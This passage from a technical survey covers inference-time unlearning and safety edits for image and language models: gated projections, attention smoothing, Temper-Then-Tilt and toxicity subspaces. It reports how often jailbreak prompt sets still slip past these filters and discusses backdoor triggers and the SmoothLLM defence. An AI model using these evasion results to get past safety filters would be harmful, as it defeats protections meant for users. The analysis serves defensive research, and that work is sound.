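The gate switched on for 86% of direct questions about the forgotten authors, 74% of the same questions inside jailbreak prompts (wording meant to get around safeguards), and 1% of unrelated questions. The remaining 14% of direct questions, about one in seven, reached the unedited model. A simple word-matching program worked as well as the encoder, which suggests that these topics are easy to recognise from their vocabulary. A forget set that shares its vocabulary with permitted questions would be a harder test.

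A hard threshold also treats similar questions very differently. With the threshold at 0.55, a question with a similarity of 0.54 gets no edit, while one with 0.56 gets the whole edit. A ramp from 0.5 to 0.6 would give them strengths of 0.4 and 0.6. If each had a feature component of 3, projection at these strengths would leave 1.8 and 1.2, instead of 3 and 0. The ramp makes the jump smaller but doesn't completely remove the feature for either question.

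### A gate on the developing image

A prompt can contain a sensitive word and still produce a harmless picture. Gong's Dynamic Semantic Steering therefore bases its gate on activations from a cross-attention layer in the middle of the denoiser, which reflect both the text and the partly formed image. In Gong's tests, these activations separated sensitive cases from harmless ones better than text embeddings did.

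Let $c_S$ be the average activation for sensitive prompts, $c_N$ a weighted average for similar safe prompts, and $\bar f$ the current activation averaged over the image. The gate computes

$$S = \frac{\cos(\bar f, c_S)}{\cos(\bar f, c_S) + \cos(\bar f, c_N)}.$$

(The full formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator.) The gate switches on when $S$ exceeds a threshold halfway between the highest score among safe calibration prompts and the lowest among sensitive ones. Because this threshold depends on only two prompts, one outlier can move it. The algorithm checks the score at steps 45, 25, 15 and 5, where lower numbers are closer to the finished image.

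If the gate is on, the method chooses the correction that minimises the squared distance to the safe centre plus $\lambda$ times the squared change to the activation. Let $u$ be the unit vector pointing from $c_N$ to $c_S$. The solution is equivalent to

$$f' = f - \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,uu^{\top}(f - c_N).$$

This is a partial projection measured from the safe centre instead of the origin. Its strength is full at $\lambda = 0$, half at $\lambda = 1$ and one third at $\lambda = 2$.

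To find safe prompts automatically, the method starts where the embeddings of the sensitive examples are densest, moves outward until the density levels off, and looks up the nearest entries in a large pool of ordinary captions. The matches need checking because, while one match for weapons is a broom against a wall, another is "A man with a knife cutting something in his hand".

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the share of images with sexual content fell from 69.4% to 0%, and the share in Van Gogh's style fell from 98% to 0%. The share with violence fell only from 85% to 35.5%. Ring-A-Bell's prompts still produced sexual content 2.5% of the time and Van Gogh's style 10% of the time. FID for ordinary captions barely changed, from 17.27 to 17.31, as expected if the gate stays off for them.

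Gong's ablation compares the places where the correction applies:

| Correction applied to | Sexual content left | Cats left | Van Gogh left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text embeddings only | 9.4% | 8.0% | 12.0% |
| Cross-attention only | 16.7% | 13.5% | 4.5% |
| Both | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

Correcting both places clearly helps. But all three versions use the gate, so the comparison doesn't measure how much of the good image quality comes from gating.

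### Choosing the region

An edit to the whole picture may disturb the background as well as the unwanted object. Example-based spatial guidance (EBSG), the method that Kil and colleagues propose, limits the change to particular regions. The engineer divides a broad concept into families, such as blood and weapons within violence. Each family has harmful keywords, example images and safe counterparts, such as "clothed person" for "naked body". The procedure during generation is:

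1. At each step, compute the direction in which the user's prompt moves the noise prediction, $d_c = \epsilon(z_t, c) - \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing)$, and the same direction $d_h$ for the harmful concept.
2. Switch the guidance on if the cosine between $d_c$ and $d_h$ exceeds a threshold, and keep it on for all later steps.
3. Use cross-attention to measure how strongly each image position matches each family's keywords and example images. Assign each position to the family that matches best, with a mask value $M_f$ between 0 and 1.
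4. Add $s\sum_f M_f \odot (d_f^{\text{safe}} - d_f^{\text{harm}})$ to the noise prediction, where $s$ is the guidance strength and $\odot$ multiplies position by position.

EBSG changes the guidance formula rather than applying a projection. Its rules for when and where to act could also control a projection, though Kil and colleagues did not test this.

The next table gives their results for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4. "Explicit" means the judge found a full violation, and "irrelevant" means the image no longer showed what the prompt asked for, for example because it had no recognisable person.

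| Prompts | Explicit, unedited | Explicit, SAFREE | Explicit, EBSG | Irrelevant, SAFREE | Irrelevant, EBSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnlearnDiff | 33.1% | 4.9% | 1.4% | 7.7% | 1.4% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 50.6% | 11.4% | 2.5% | 5.1% | 1.3% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 63.8% | 20.2% | 15.4% | 4.4% | 0.4% |
| P4D | 74.2% | 21.2% | 2.6% | 7.9% | 0.0% |

EBSG does better in every row, although the MMA-Diffusion attack still often succeeds. Across the seven kinds of harmful content, EBSG's average safety rate was 73.6% with one concept removed at a time and 73.1% with all seven removed together. There were only 60 prompts per kind, and the judge agreed with human raters 82.6% of the time, so small differences mean little.

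Without the step gate, guidance ran at every step, and the average safety rate dropped from 73.6% to 63.8%. The match between images and prompts also fell. The safety rate probably dropped because constant guidance damaged more images, and irrelevant images count as failures. The gate did not help in every category, since the safety rate for illegal activity rose from 46.7% to 51.7% without it.

The masks mattered about as much. The average was 65.7% without the keyword masks and 65.0% without the image masks. Using one direction for a whole concept, instead of one per family, gave 67.6%. EBSG's drawback is that the extra noise predictions and masks make each image take about 5.3 times as long as an unedited one.

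### When projection removes the right direction and still fails

Even a perfect gate does not help if the edit it controls cannot change the output. *InstantForget* (Yu, 2026) tested projection under ideal conditions on image classifiers with a backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes the classifier choose an attacker's class whenever the input contains a certain trigger. Yu took 5,000 pairs of images, one with the trigger and one without, and applied an SVD to the differences in their activations, as in the contrast procedure. Yu tried ranks from 1 to 256 and strengths from 0.1 to 1. The table gives the best result for each trigger on ResNet-18, a standard image classifier.

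| Trigger | Attack success after projection | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets (a small patch) | 13.9% | −0.67 |
| WaNet (a slight warp) | 68.3% | +0.11 |
| Blended (a faint overlay) | 88.8% | +0.44 |
| SIG (a wave pattern) | 94.1% | +0.75 |

The best setting was always one direction at full strength, so neither a higher rank nor a lower strength would have helped. The direction was almost parallel to the one the classifier uses to recognise the attacker's class, so it was not wrong either.

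The gap in the last column explains the failures. Suppose the attacker's class scores 10 and the runner-up scores 4, a margin of 6. Projection lowers the first score by 3 and raises the second by 1. The attacker's class still wins, 7 to 5. In general, let $m$ be the margin, $\delta_t$ the drop in the attacker's score and $\delta_o$ the rise in the best other score. The prediction changes if

$$m - (\delta_t + \delta_o) < 0.$$

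Across the four triggers, with three training runs each, this gap correlated at −0.98 with the share of predictions that changed. The decision depended on more than the removed direction. Something similar could happen in a generator if enough evidence for a concept lies outside the estimated subspace.

InstantForget therefore uses a different correction. It fits the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of activations from clean images, and measures how unusual a new activation is by its squared Mahalanobis distance,

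$$s(h) = (h - \mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu),$$

which counts a deviation more heavily in directions where clean images vary little. The threshold flags 10% of clean validation images. The method replaces each flagged activation with the average clean activation of all classes except the attacker's, and leaves the others unchanged.

This cut average attack success from 99.5% to 7.1%, though WaNet, the hardest case, still succeeded 27.7% of the time. Accuracy on clean images also fell from 95.4% to 89.2%, and accuracy on the attacker's class fell from 96.9% to 84.7%, because the gate flags some clean images by mistake.

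In the ablation, the choice of replacement mattered as much as the gate. With the same gate, replacing flagged activations with zeros left attack success at 99.8%, and replacing them with the average over all clean images left it at 83.1%. Replacing every activation stopped the attack completely but reduced accuracy to 9.8%, about chance for ten classes.

Yu's experiments cover eight types of image classifier, two sets of medical images and one classifier of 3D shapes, but no generative models. On two of the image classifiers, the gate caught few of the triggered images (10.1% on VGG16-BN and 27.2% on EfficientNet-B0), so the reset seldom ran. The reset also needs a known class to avoid and an average of the other classes to substitute. A generator has no obvious equivalent, since the average activation of many different pictures may not produce a sensible picture.

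### Early and late steps

A diffusion model forms an image's layout in the early denoising steps and adds detail later. In *Set You Straight*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) showed how this affects the timing of an edit. They began a 50-step run with normal classifier-free guidance, then reversed its sign partway through to push the image away from what the prompt described.

Steps count down from 50. Reversing at step 45 spoiled the structure of the image, while reversing at step 25 changed only fine details. Reversing at step 35 removed the requested attribute and left a natural picture. For example, a doctor became a fashion model, and a man became a woman. Li and colleagues show only a few example images, without success rates, and they used the finding to design a fine-tuning method rather than a gate.

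The best step at which to start the edit probably depends on the target. An edit that removes an object has to begin before the object takes shape, while one that removes a surface texture can start later. Projection may also be safer than reversal in the early steps, because it removes a component without pushing the image in the opposite direction. SAFREE seems to edit only the earliest steps, yet it keeps ordinary images close to their prompts.

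EBSG starts when the developing image begins to move toward the concept, so it does not need a single starting step for all prompts. Starting late has a further risk for projection because the directions can change between steps. This may be why CASE needs activations from more than one step.

### When the gate flickers

A gate that is recomputed at every step may switch on and off when the score stays near its threshold. For example, if an activation has a feature component of 3 at each of four steps and a hard gate sets projection strengths of 0, 1, 0 and 1, the remaining components are 3, 0, 3 and 0. Later layers then receive very different inputs from one step to the next.

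A running average makes the changes smaller. If $g_t$ is the gate's decision at step $t$, the smoothed strength is

$$\alpha_t = 0.5\,\alpha_{t-1} + 0.5\,g_t.$$

The next table compares this rule with two alternatives. Its numbers come from simple arithmetic that ignores how each denoising step affects the next.

| Rule | Strength at each step | Component left | Average left | Largest jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
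| No smoothing | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 3, 0, 3, 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Running average, starting at 0 | 0, 0.5, 0.25, 0.625 | 3, 1.5, 2.25, 1.125 | 1.97 | 1.5 |
| Running average, starting at 1 | 0.5, 0.75, 0.375, 0.6875 | 1.5, 0.75, 1.875, 0.9375 | 1.27 | 1.125 |
| Stay on after the first detection | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 0.75 | 3 |

Starting the average at 0 halves the largest jump but raises the average remainder from 1.5 to 1.97, so smoothing can let the feature back in. The increase comes from the slow start, and the average remainder would settle back to 1.5 if the flicker continued for many steps. But in image generation the delay comes in the early steps, when an object may already be taking shape. The smoothed gate also never reaches full strength, so some of the feature gets through at every step.

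Starting the average at 1 avoids the delay, but it also edits the first few steps of every harmless request. EBSG keeps the edit on after the first detection. This removes the feature most completely, and the edit changes abruptly only once, but one false alarm is enough to alter the rest of the image.

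## Smoothing attention and output probabilities

Gates and running averages control how strongly an edit applies. An engineer can also smooth the model's attention weights and next-token probabilities. Both come from a softmax, so the usual method is to divide the scores by a temperature above 1 before the softmax, which makes the results more even. For scores of 2 and 1, a temperature of 2 changes the split from 73% and 27% to 62% and 38%.

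No published method seems to combine subspace projection with this kind of smoothing. SAFREE uses projection and also rescales image frequencies, and Sarwar and colleagues' defence filters prompt embeddings after a projection, but neither flattens attention or output probabilities. The case for combining them therefore rests on separate evidence about each.

### Projection inside a few attention heads

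The closest work applies projection inside the attention layers. Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, tried to stop Stable Diffusion from reproducing training images almost exactly, which it does for certain prompts. A cross-attention layer contains several heads, and each head computes its own attention weights. Classifier-free guidance already runs the model with the user's prompt and with an empty one, so Lian and colleagues compared each head's attention weights in the two runs:

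$$S = 1 - \cos(A^{c}, A^{u}).$$

Here $A^c$ holds the weights for the user's prompt and $A^u$ those for the empty prompt. For memorised images, a few heads in the early layers scored far higher than the rest. Shrinking the outputs of the three highest-scoring heads in each early layer greatly reduced copying, while shrinking those of the three lowest-scoring heads had almost no effect.

Their method has three steps:

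1. At the first denoising step, score the heads in the first four cross-attention layers and select the top three in each.
2. For each selected head, subtract its activation for the empty prompt from its activation for the user's prompt, $r = h^c - h^u$.
3. Remove the component of $h^c$ along $r$:

$$h' = h^c - \lambda\,\frac{r^{\top}h^c}{\lVert r \rVert^2}\,r.$$

This method needs no forget set because it computes the direction from the current prompt. But within those heads it removes whatever the prompt contributes, whether or not the model memorised it. At $\lambda = 1$ it removes even more than the prompt added relative to the empty prompt. If $h^c = (3, 1)$ and $h^u = (1, 1)$, the result is $(0, 1)$, whose first component is smaller than that of $h^u$.

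The next table shows the effect of editing more layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The copying score compares each image with the nearest training image. Lower copying scores and higher CLIP scores are better.

| Layers edited | Copying score | CLIP score (×100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.512 | 30.1 |
| First 4 | 0.158 | 25.9 |
| First 8 | 0.110 | 22.6 |
| All 16 | 0.069 | 17.4 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first four layers, though even there the match with the prompt gets worse. Weakening the edit by lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.7 made little difference, raising the copying score to 0.170 and the CLIP score to 26.4.

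Lian and colleagues compared their projection with an earlier method that adjusts the attention weights directly. *Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention* (2024) proposes ignoring the summary tokens that follow the prompt's words and raising the score of the start-of-text token. Raising that score takes weight away from the words that trigger a memorised image. Suppose the start token has 20% of the weight, a trigger word 70% and another word 10%. Multiplying the start token's share by four, then rescaling all three so they sum to 100%, gives 50%, 44% and 6%.

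For 500 samples, this adjustment took 1,090 seconds and the projection took 1,115. At the same level of copying, the projected model's images matched their prompts better. Lian and colleagues tested the two methods against each other, so their results don't show whether using both would help.

A simpler option is to weaken the prompt's influence everywhere by lowering the guidance strength. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) reports that this reduces memorisation but also makes images worse and less faithful to their prompts.

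### Temper-Then-Tilt

A language model that has memorised a fact may give the next word of that fact a probability close to 1. The method of Block, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *Temper-Then-Tilt*, flattens such peaks and then moves probability away from the forgotten material. It has three steps:

1. Train a small classifier on retained and forgotten text. For each possible next token $y$ after a text $x$, it estimates the probability $f(x, y)$ that the continuation belongs to the retained data.
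2. During generation, raise each of the model's token probabilities to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is the temperature. This is the "temper" step.
3. Multiply each result by the classifier's score and rescale so that the total is 1. This is the "tilt" step.

Together, the last two steps give

$$\hat p(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)^{1/T}\, f(x, y).$$

The multiplication follows from Bayes' rule. If a model has learned a mixture of retained and forgotten data, multiplying its probabilities by the true probability that each output came from the retained data gives exactly that data's distribution. A perfect classifier would therefore need no tempering.

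A real classifier makes errors, and its score can be outweighed when the model gives an unwanted token a high probability. Suppose the unwanted token has a probability of 0.90 and a retain score of 0.1, while two alternatives each have a probability of 0.05 and a retain score of 0.9.

| Rule | Unwanted token | Each alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Re-weighted only | 0.50 | 0.25 |
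| Tempered only, $T = 2$ | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| Tempered, then re-weighted | 0.19 | 0.40 |

The classifier multiplies the odds of each alternative over the unwanted token by 9, but the model makes the unwanted token 18 times as likely as each alternative. Tempering at $T = 2$ reduces the model's factor to its square root, about 4.2. This is less than 9, so each alternative is now more likely than the unwanted token.

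### Why re-weighting alone can fail

Block and colleagues prove that an accurate classifier is not enough when the forgotten data is highly concentrated. Let $\gamma$ be the share of the data to forget, and let $\delta$ be the classifier's excess loss, which is its average loss minus the lowest possible average loss. They measure leakage by the forget error, the average gap between the new distribution and the correct one at points drawn from the forgotten data.

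In the worst case, the retained and forgotten data never overlap and the classifier makes mistakes only on the forgotten data. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the classifier can give every forgotten example a 9.5% chance of being retained. The re-weighted model then still produces forgotten material about 1% of the time. If all the forgotten data lies in an interval 0.001 wide, that 1% makes the probability density there about 10, when it should be zero.

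In general, the upper limit on the forget error without tempering is

$$\lVert p_f \rVert_\infty \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{1-\gamma}},$$

where $\lVert p_f \rVert_\infty$ is the highest density of the forgotten data. The worst case shows that the error really can grow in proportion to this peak. With tempering, the limit depends on $\lVert p_f \rVert_\infty^{1/T}$ instead. A peak of 1,000 then counts as about 32 at $T = 2$. In exchange, the limit falls more slowly as the classifier improves, and tempering adds an error of its own that remains even with a perfect classifier.

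Another option is to sharpen the classifier by squaring its scores. In the small example this works better than tempering, leaving the unwanted token at 0.10. But if the model gives the unwanted token 0.9998 and each alternative 0.0001, squaring leaves it at 0.98, while tempering at $T = 2$ leaves it at 0.85. Neither is good enough in this case, but tempering helps more because it lowers the model's peak directly.

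The theorems assume continuous outputs, whose probability density can be arbitrarily high. A token's probability cannot exceed 1, so the support for tempering in language models comes mainly from experiments.

Block and colleagues also tested tempering on Gaussian distributions, a setting closer to the theory. When the forgotten distribution was extremely narrow, raising the temperature from 1 to 3 steadily reduced the forget error. When it was as wide as the retained distribution, leaving out tempering worked best. The error on retained data rose with temperature in every case. With a moderately narrow forgotten distribution and 400 training samples, the classifier was good enough that tempering no longer helped.

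### Temper-Then-Tilt on TOFU

The language-model test used Llama 3.1 8B and TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. The forget quality score compares the edited model with one retrained without the forgotten authors, using the probability each model assigns to wrong answers relative to a correct one. A score near 1 means that a statistical test could not distinguish the two models. The utility score measures how closely a model's generated answers to other questions match the reference answers, and the unedited model scores 0.948.

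| Temperature | Forget quality, 5% of authors | Utility | Forget quality, 10% of authors | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no tempering) | 0.000 | 0.936 | 0.000 | 0.942 |
| 1.5 | 0.008 | 0.934 | 0.001 | 0.931 |
| 2.0 | 0.586 | 0.905 | 0.191 | 0.893 |
| 2.5 | 0.914 | 0.900 | 0.671 | 0.899 |
| 3.0 | 0.458 | 0.902 | 0.576 | 0.910 |

SimNPO, a strong fine-tuning method, reached a forget quality of 0.745 for 5% of authors and 0.536 for 10%, with lower utility in both cases. ULD also leaves the original model frozen and re-weights its outputs, but it uses a second language model and no tempering. Its forget quality was only 0.169 for 5% and 0.012 for 10%.

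Every row of the temperature table includes the classifier, so the table doesn't show the effect of tempering alone. Tempering might account for part of the gain, because flattening the probabilities brings those of right and wrong answers closer together, as they would be in a model that never learned the facts.

The method also makes the model less confident in answers it should retain, which the utility score obscures. When the method made the model forget 5% of authors, the average probability per token of the correct answers about the retained authors fell from 0.991 to 0.415, while the overlap between written and reference answers fell only from 0.995 to 0.983. The overlap test always takes the most likely token, and tempering never changes which token that is. The effect would be larger in a chatbot that samples its words at random. At 0.415 per token, it would produce a given ten-token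 answer about once in 6,600 attempts, compared with 91% of the time at 0.991. Some other wordings would also be correct, but the risk of a wrong name or date clearly rises.

The classifier is a linear layer on top of the frozen model's last activations. It has 2.65 million parameters, about 0.03% as many as the model, and training it takes 5 to 7 seconds once the activations are stored. The original weights never change, so the method is training-free in the sense used for the sparse autoencoder methods, but the classifier needs gradient training on examples from both the forget and retain sets. Like other inference-time edits, the method leaves the forgotten facts in the base model.

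### Attention Smoothing

Attention scores can have a temperature too. Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*, apply one to every attention layer of a language model:

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\tau\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

Setting $\tau > 1$ spreads each token's attention more evenly over the text before it. To see what the model loses, the researchers took questions and answers from TOFU's forget set and had GPT-4o mark the factual words in each answer. They then measured the probability the smoothed model assigned to each correct token. As $\tau$ rose, the probability of factual tokens fell much faster than that of grammatical tokens such as "is" and "the".

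This makes sense because a fact often depends on a few specific earlier words. To give an author's birthplace, the model has to pick out the author's name in the question, whereas it can often predict "the" from the sentence's general structure. When Zare Zade and colleagues smoothed one layer at a time, layers 3 to 8 had the largest effects. These early layers may be a good place to look for factual directions to project out, although the experiment did not test projection.

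They also offer a proof that some range of temperatures removes facts and preserves fluency. The proof assumes that factual tokens need focused attention and grammatical ones do not. It also assumes that forgetting begins at a lower temperature than the loss of fluency, which is most of the conclusion. The measurements are better evidence. Useful temperatures were between about 2 and 3, and values above 4 almost always produced gibberish.

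In Attention Smoothing, Zare Zade and colleagues use a frozen, smoothed copy of the model as a teacher and fine-tune the original to match its predictions on the forget set. A second objective preserves the original behaviour on the retain set. This limits the smoothing to the forget set, since flattening attention everywhere would damage other facts. Users run the fine-tuned model, not the smoothed copy, so Attention Smoothing is a training method, and its final scores provide little evidence about how well smoothing attention during generation would work.

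Fine-tuning the model to forget 10% of the authors in TOFU raised a combined forgetting score from 3.2 to 78.7 out of 100, while utility fell only from 75.9 to 73.8. With a teacher smoothed only in layers 6 to 8, the forgetting score was 77.1 and utility was 71.6. Removing facts about real people from Llama 3 8B had a larger side effect, as accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 75.5% to 68.8% or 63.9%, depending on the second objective.

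An engineer could skip the training and raise the attention temperature only when a gate detects a forbidden topic. The measurements on the smoothed copy suggest that answers would stay grammatical but lose facts. The model might therefore write a fluent but wrong answer, so a refusal may be safer for the user.

### Averaging over noisy copies

Another way to smooth a model is to run it on several slightly altered copies of an input and combine the results. Randomized smoothing does this for classifiers by adding random noise to an input many times and taking the most common answer. *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) describes it as one of the best ways to guarantee that small changes to an input cannot change a classifier's answer. The strength of the guarantee depends on how accurate the classifier is on noisy inputs.

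The guarantee is for single labels, so it does not transfer directly to a generator, which outputs images or paragraphs. It could apply to a hard gate, which acts as a two-class classifier. Averaging the gate's score over several copies would also make the decision less sensitive to small changes in wording. If random variation moves the score by about 0.04, averaging 16 independent copies reduces this to about 0.01. Averaging does not correct a gate that consistently misses a topic.

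Averaging activations around a fixed projection, however, gains nothing from the projection itself. Projection is linear, so

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(I - UU^{\top})h_j = (I - UU^{\top})\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}h_j\right).$$

If the noise averages to zero and enters at the layer being edited, the result is the ordinary projected activation. Noise can change the result only if it passes through a nonlinear step, such as a gate or another layer.

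*SmoothLLM* is an existing defense against jailbreaks for language models. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes how it makes $N$ altered copies of a prompt, runs the model on all of them and checks whether each answer is a successful jailbreak. It then takes a majority vote on these results and returns one of the answers that agree with the majority.

For unlearning, the check would look for the forgotten fact instead. Suppose each copy has an independent 30% chance of revealing it. A majority vote over five copies lowers the chance of returning a revealing answer to 16%. But if each copy has a 70% chance, the vote raises it to 84%. Voting therefore helps only when the edit works on most copies. If the check is reliable, it would be better to return any answer that passes than to follow the majority.

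The model must generate a complete answer for each copy of the prompt. An image model that makes two noise predictions at each of 50 steps needs 100 runs of the denoiser for one picture, and 1,000 for ten copies. Averaging the finished pictures would also blur them, because the same object may appear in a different place in each one. Averaging only the gate's score takes much less compute, especially when the gate uses a small separate encoder.

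There seems to be no direct test of averaging over noisy inputs as a method of unlearning in generative models. The nearest results come from training:

- *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) perturbs a language model's weights while fine-tuning it to forget, and reports better resistance to adversarial prompts.
- *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) adds noise to activations during unlearning so that the model also forgets similar texts. An initial version left the unlearning incomplete.
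- *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) trains a classifier of the model's activations on deliberately disturbed examples, then uses it to guide the forgetting.

*Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) uses "smoothing" in a different sense, to mean mixing ordinary examples into the training signal for forgetting.

*M-ErasureBench* (2025) introduces IRECE, a method for image models that uses noise during generation but does no averaging. IRECE finds the regions of a partly generated image that match an erased concept and replaces them with random noise at a single step, and the model then redraws them. It finds the regions using attention maps from the unedited model, so the operator has to keep a copy of a model that can still produce the concept.

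### Side effects and the order of operations

| What the smoothing acts on | What it reduces | What it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | Overconfident outputs, including memorised answers | Less precise facts, especially with random sampling |
| Attention weights | Reliance on a few trigger words | Less precise facts, then gibberish at high temperatures |
| Gate scores over noisy copies | Abrupt changes between similar prompts | More runs of the gate |
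| Finished images over noisy copies | Differences between individual runs | Blur, and many more runs of the model |

Tempering can also undo part of a projection's effect. Suppose a projection has reduced an unwanted token's probability to 0.01, with two alternatives at 0.90 and 0.09. Tempering at $T = 2$ raises the unwanted token to 0.074. A classifier with the same retain scores as before would then lower it to 0.009, compared with 0.001 without tempering. So an engineer who combines tempering with projection should temper only where the unwanted output still dominates after the projection.

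## Results in language, speech, video and world models

In Stable Diffusion, the prompt influences the image through cross-attention, so researchers know where to edit. A language model has no separate pathway for the prompt, a speech model copies a voice from a recording, and a world model stores information about the past in a hidden state. Outside text-to-image models, researchers therefore had to find the right layers as well as the right directions.

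### Toxic language

Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward network, which processes one token's vector at a time and adds its result back to that vector. The result is a weighted sum of stored vectors:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i m_i(x)\,v_i.$$

In *Projecting Out the Malice*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce insults and obscenities in two small models by switching off the stored vectors $v_i$ that most resemble toxic language. Removing the 500 most toxic vectors lowered a 0-to-1 toxicity score by only 0.08 on GPT-2 Medium and 0.04 on Qwen3-0.6B. The remaining vectors can still add up to the same toxic direction, and a vector that looks harmless can contribute swear words when its weight $m_i$ is negative.

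Their own method, GLOSS, removes the directions themselves:

1. Run the model on 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences, and apply an SVD to the differences in feed-forward output at each layer.
2. Multiply each direction by the model's output matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Count how many of the top tokens are on a list of bad words.
3. Pool the directions from all layers, keep those that score well above average, and use PCA to reduce them to one shared subspace.
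4. Project this subspace out of the feed-forward output weights, $W' = (I - UU^{\top})W$, from an early or middle layer onward.

The ranking in step 2 matters because the contrast alone found swear words mainly in the middle layers. In the first layers, the top direction reflected unrelated context words, and in GPT-2's last layers it reflected punctuation and words like "the". Without the ranking, toxicity on Qwen3-8B rose from 0.253 to 0.298 and the text got worse.

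The next table gives the toxicity of outputs for prompts chosen to provoke it. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. ProFS is an earlier projection method that uses a separate subspace for each layer.

| Model | Directions removed | Toxicity, unedited | Toxicity, ProFS | Toxicity, GLOSS | Perplexity, unedited | Perplexity, GLOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
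| Qwen3-4B | 12 of 2,560 | 0.471 | 0.277 | 0.262 | 11.85 | 14.03 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 of 4,096 | 0.452 | 0.317 | 0.253 | 10.60 | 11.38 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 of 5,120 | 0.469 | 0.227 | 0.214 | 9.67 | 10.14 |
| GPT-J 6B | 5 of 4,096 | 0.453 | 0.374 | 0.283 | 13.24 | 14.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 4,096 | 0.427 | 0.296 | 0.245 | 9.71 | 11.16 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8 of 3,584 | 0.424 | 0.231 | 0.228 | 15.76 | 17.37 |

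GLOSS also has lower perplexity than ProFS on all six models. However, having the model check its own answers and regenerate the toxic ones is much simpler and works nearly as well as GLOSS. This reduced toxicity to between 0.24 and 0.30 and hardly changed perplexity. The check requires extra runs of the model and is as easy to remove as any output filter.

Removing random subspaces of the same size did not reduce toxicity, so the reduction depends on the estimated directions. With 50 example pairs, toxicity on Qwen3-8B fell only to 0.428, while 2,000 pairs did no better than 500.

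Duan and colleagues argue that all layers share the toxic subspace, but one of their tests could hardly have failed. They added 100 times a middle-layer direction $d$ to the average activation $x$ of other layers, and found that the top vocabulary tokens became obscene. With output matrix $E$, the token scores are

$$E(x + 100\,d) = Ex + 100\,Ed.$$

The second term is the same whatever layer $x$ comes from and is usually much larger than the first. The high similarity between directions from neighbouring middle layers is better evidence, though it does not extend to the whole network.

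Even if the subspace is shared, editing every layer isn't safe. *GloSS over Toxicity* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, projected from a chosen starting layer through the last one. Mistral 7B normally has a perplexity of 7.5. Starting at layer 3 raised it to 9.7, while starting at layer 2 raised it to 231.7 and ruined the model. The earlier version also needed more directions for some models, including 45 for Mistral 7B and 21 for OPT 6.7B.

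GLOSS removes mostly explicit vocabulary, because it uses a list of bad words to choose the directions. The main test also scores only the first ten tokens of each answer. The published lists of top tokens seem to support this reading, but they need checking because the lists for Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 are identical to those the earlier version gives for OPT and Mistral.

Some example outputs show a different side effect. One prompt begins a woman's account of where a man put his hand. The original Llama 3.1 continues with a sexual assault, while the edited model has him go through her wallet. The toxicity score improves, but the account now describes a different crime. Perplexity would not detect this change. On Qwen3-14B, a separate score for overlap with reference text from Wikipedia fell from 0.486 to 0.378, although perplexity rose by only 5%.

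### A toxicity subspace from gradients

*Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the directions from the model's own toxic output. The model continues 2,000 prompts, and a classifier scores each continuation for toxicity, then rescores it with each token masked in turn. A token counts as toxic if masking it lowers the score by at least 0.5.

For each toxic token $y$, they compute the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the last layer's activation $h$. This is the direction in which a small change to $h$ would make the token more likely fastest. If the output layer multiplies $h$ by a matrix whose row for token $v$ is $w_v$, the gradient is

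$$\nabla_h \log p(y) = w_y - \sum_v p(v)\,w_v.$$

Each gradient is the toxic token's output vector minus the average of all output vectors, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities. An SVD of many such gradients therefore gives a subspace close to the one spanned by toxic tokens' output vectors. The method is still training-free because it never uses the gradients to update the weights.

During generation, the method subtracts a share $\beta$ of the activation's component in this subspace. The value of $\beta$ was 0.5 for Mistral 7B, 0.6 for its fine-tuned version, 0.3 for GPT-J and 0.1 for GPT-2 Medium.

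| Model | Toxicity, before | Toxicity, after | Perplexity, before | Perplexity, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50.4% | 31.4% | 7.71 | 9.19 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 39.3% | 25.9% | 8.96 | 12.18 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50.9% | 36.2% | 13.35 | 15.31 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 54.3% | 53.9% | 30.01 | 30.16 |

Singh and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 Medium is too small for this kind of control, but a simpler explanation is that they keep 1,024 directions for every model, and GPT-2 Medium's activations have only 1,024 entries. The subspace is then the whole space, and the edit multiplies every activation by 0.9. This acts like a slightly higher temperature, or does nothing if a normalisation layer follows. ProFS more than halved toxicity on the same model, which also suggests that the model's size is not the problem.

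For Mistral 7B, 1,024 directions are a quarter of the space, so the method's success there is no evidence that toxicity occupies only a few directions. The method also affects much more than a GLOSS edit does, which may be why perplexity rose by 15% to 36% on the three larger models. However, average accuracy on seven reading and reasoning tests barely changed, going from 69.6% to 70.0% on Mistral 7B.

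The comparison of editing schedules is more useful for practice:

| Edit on Mistral 7B | Toxicity | Perplexity |
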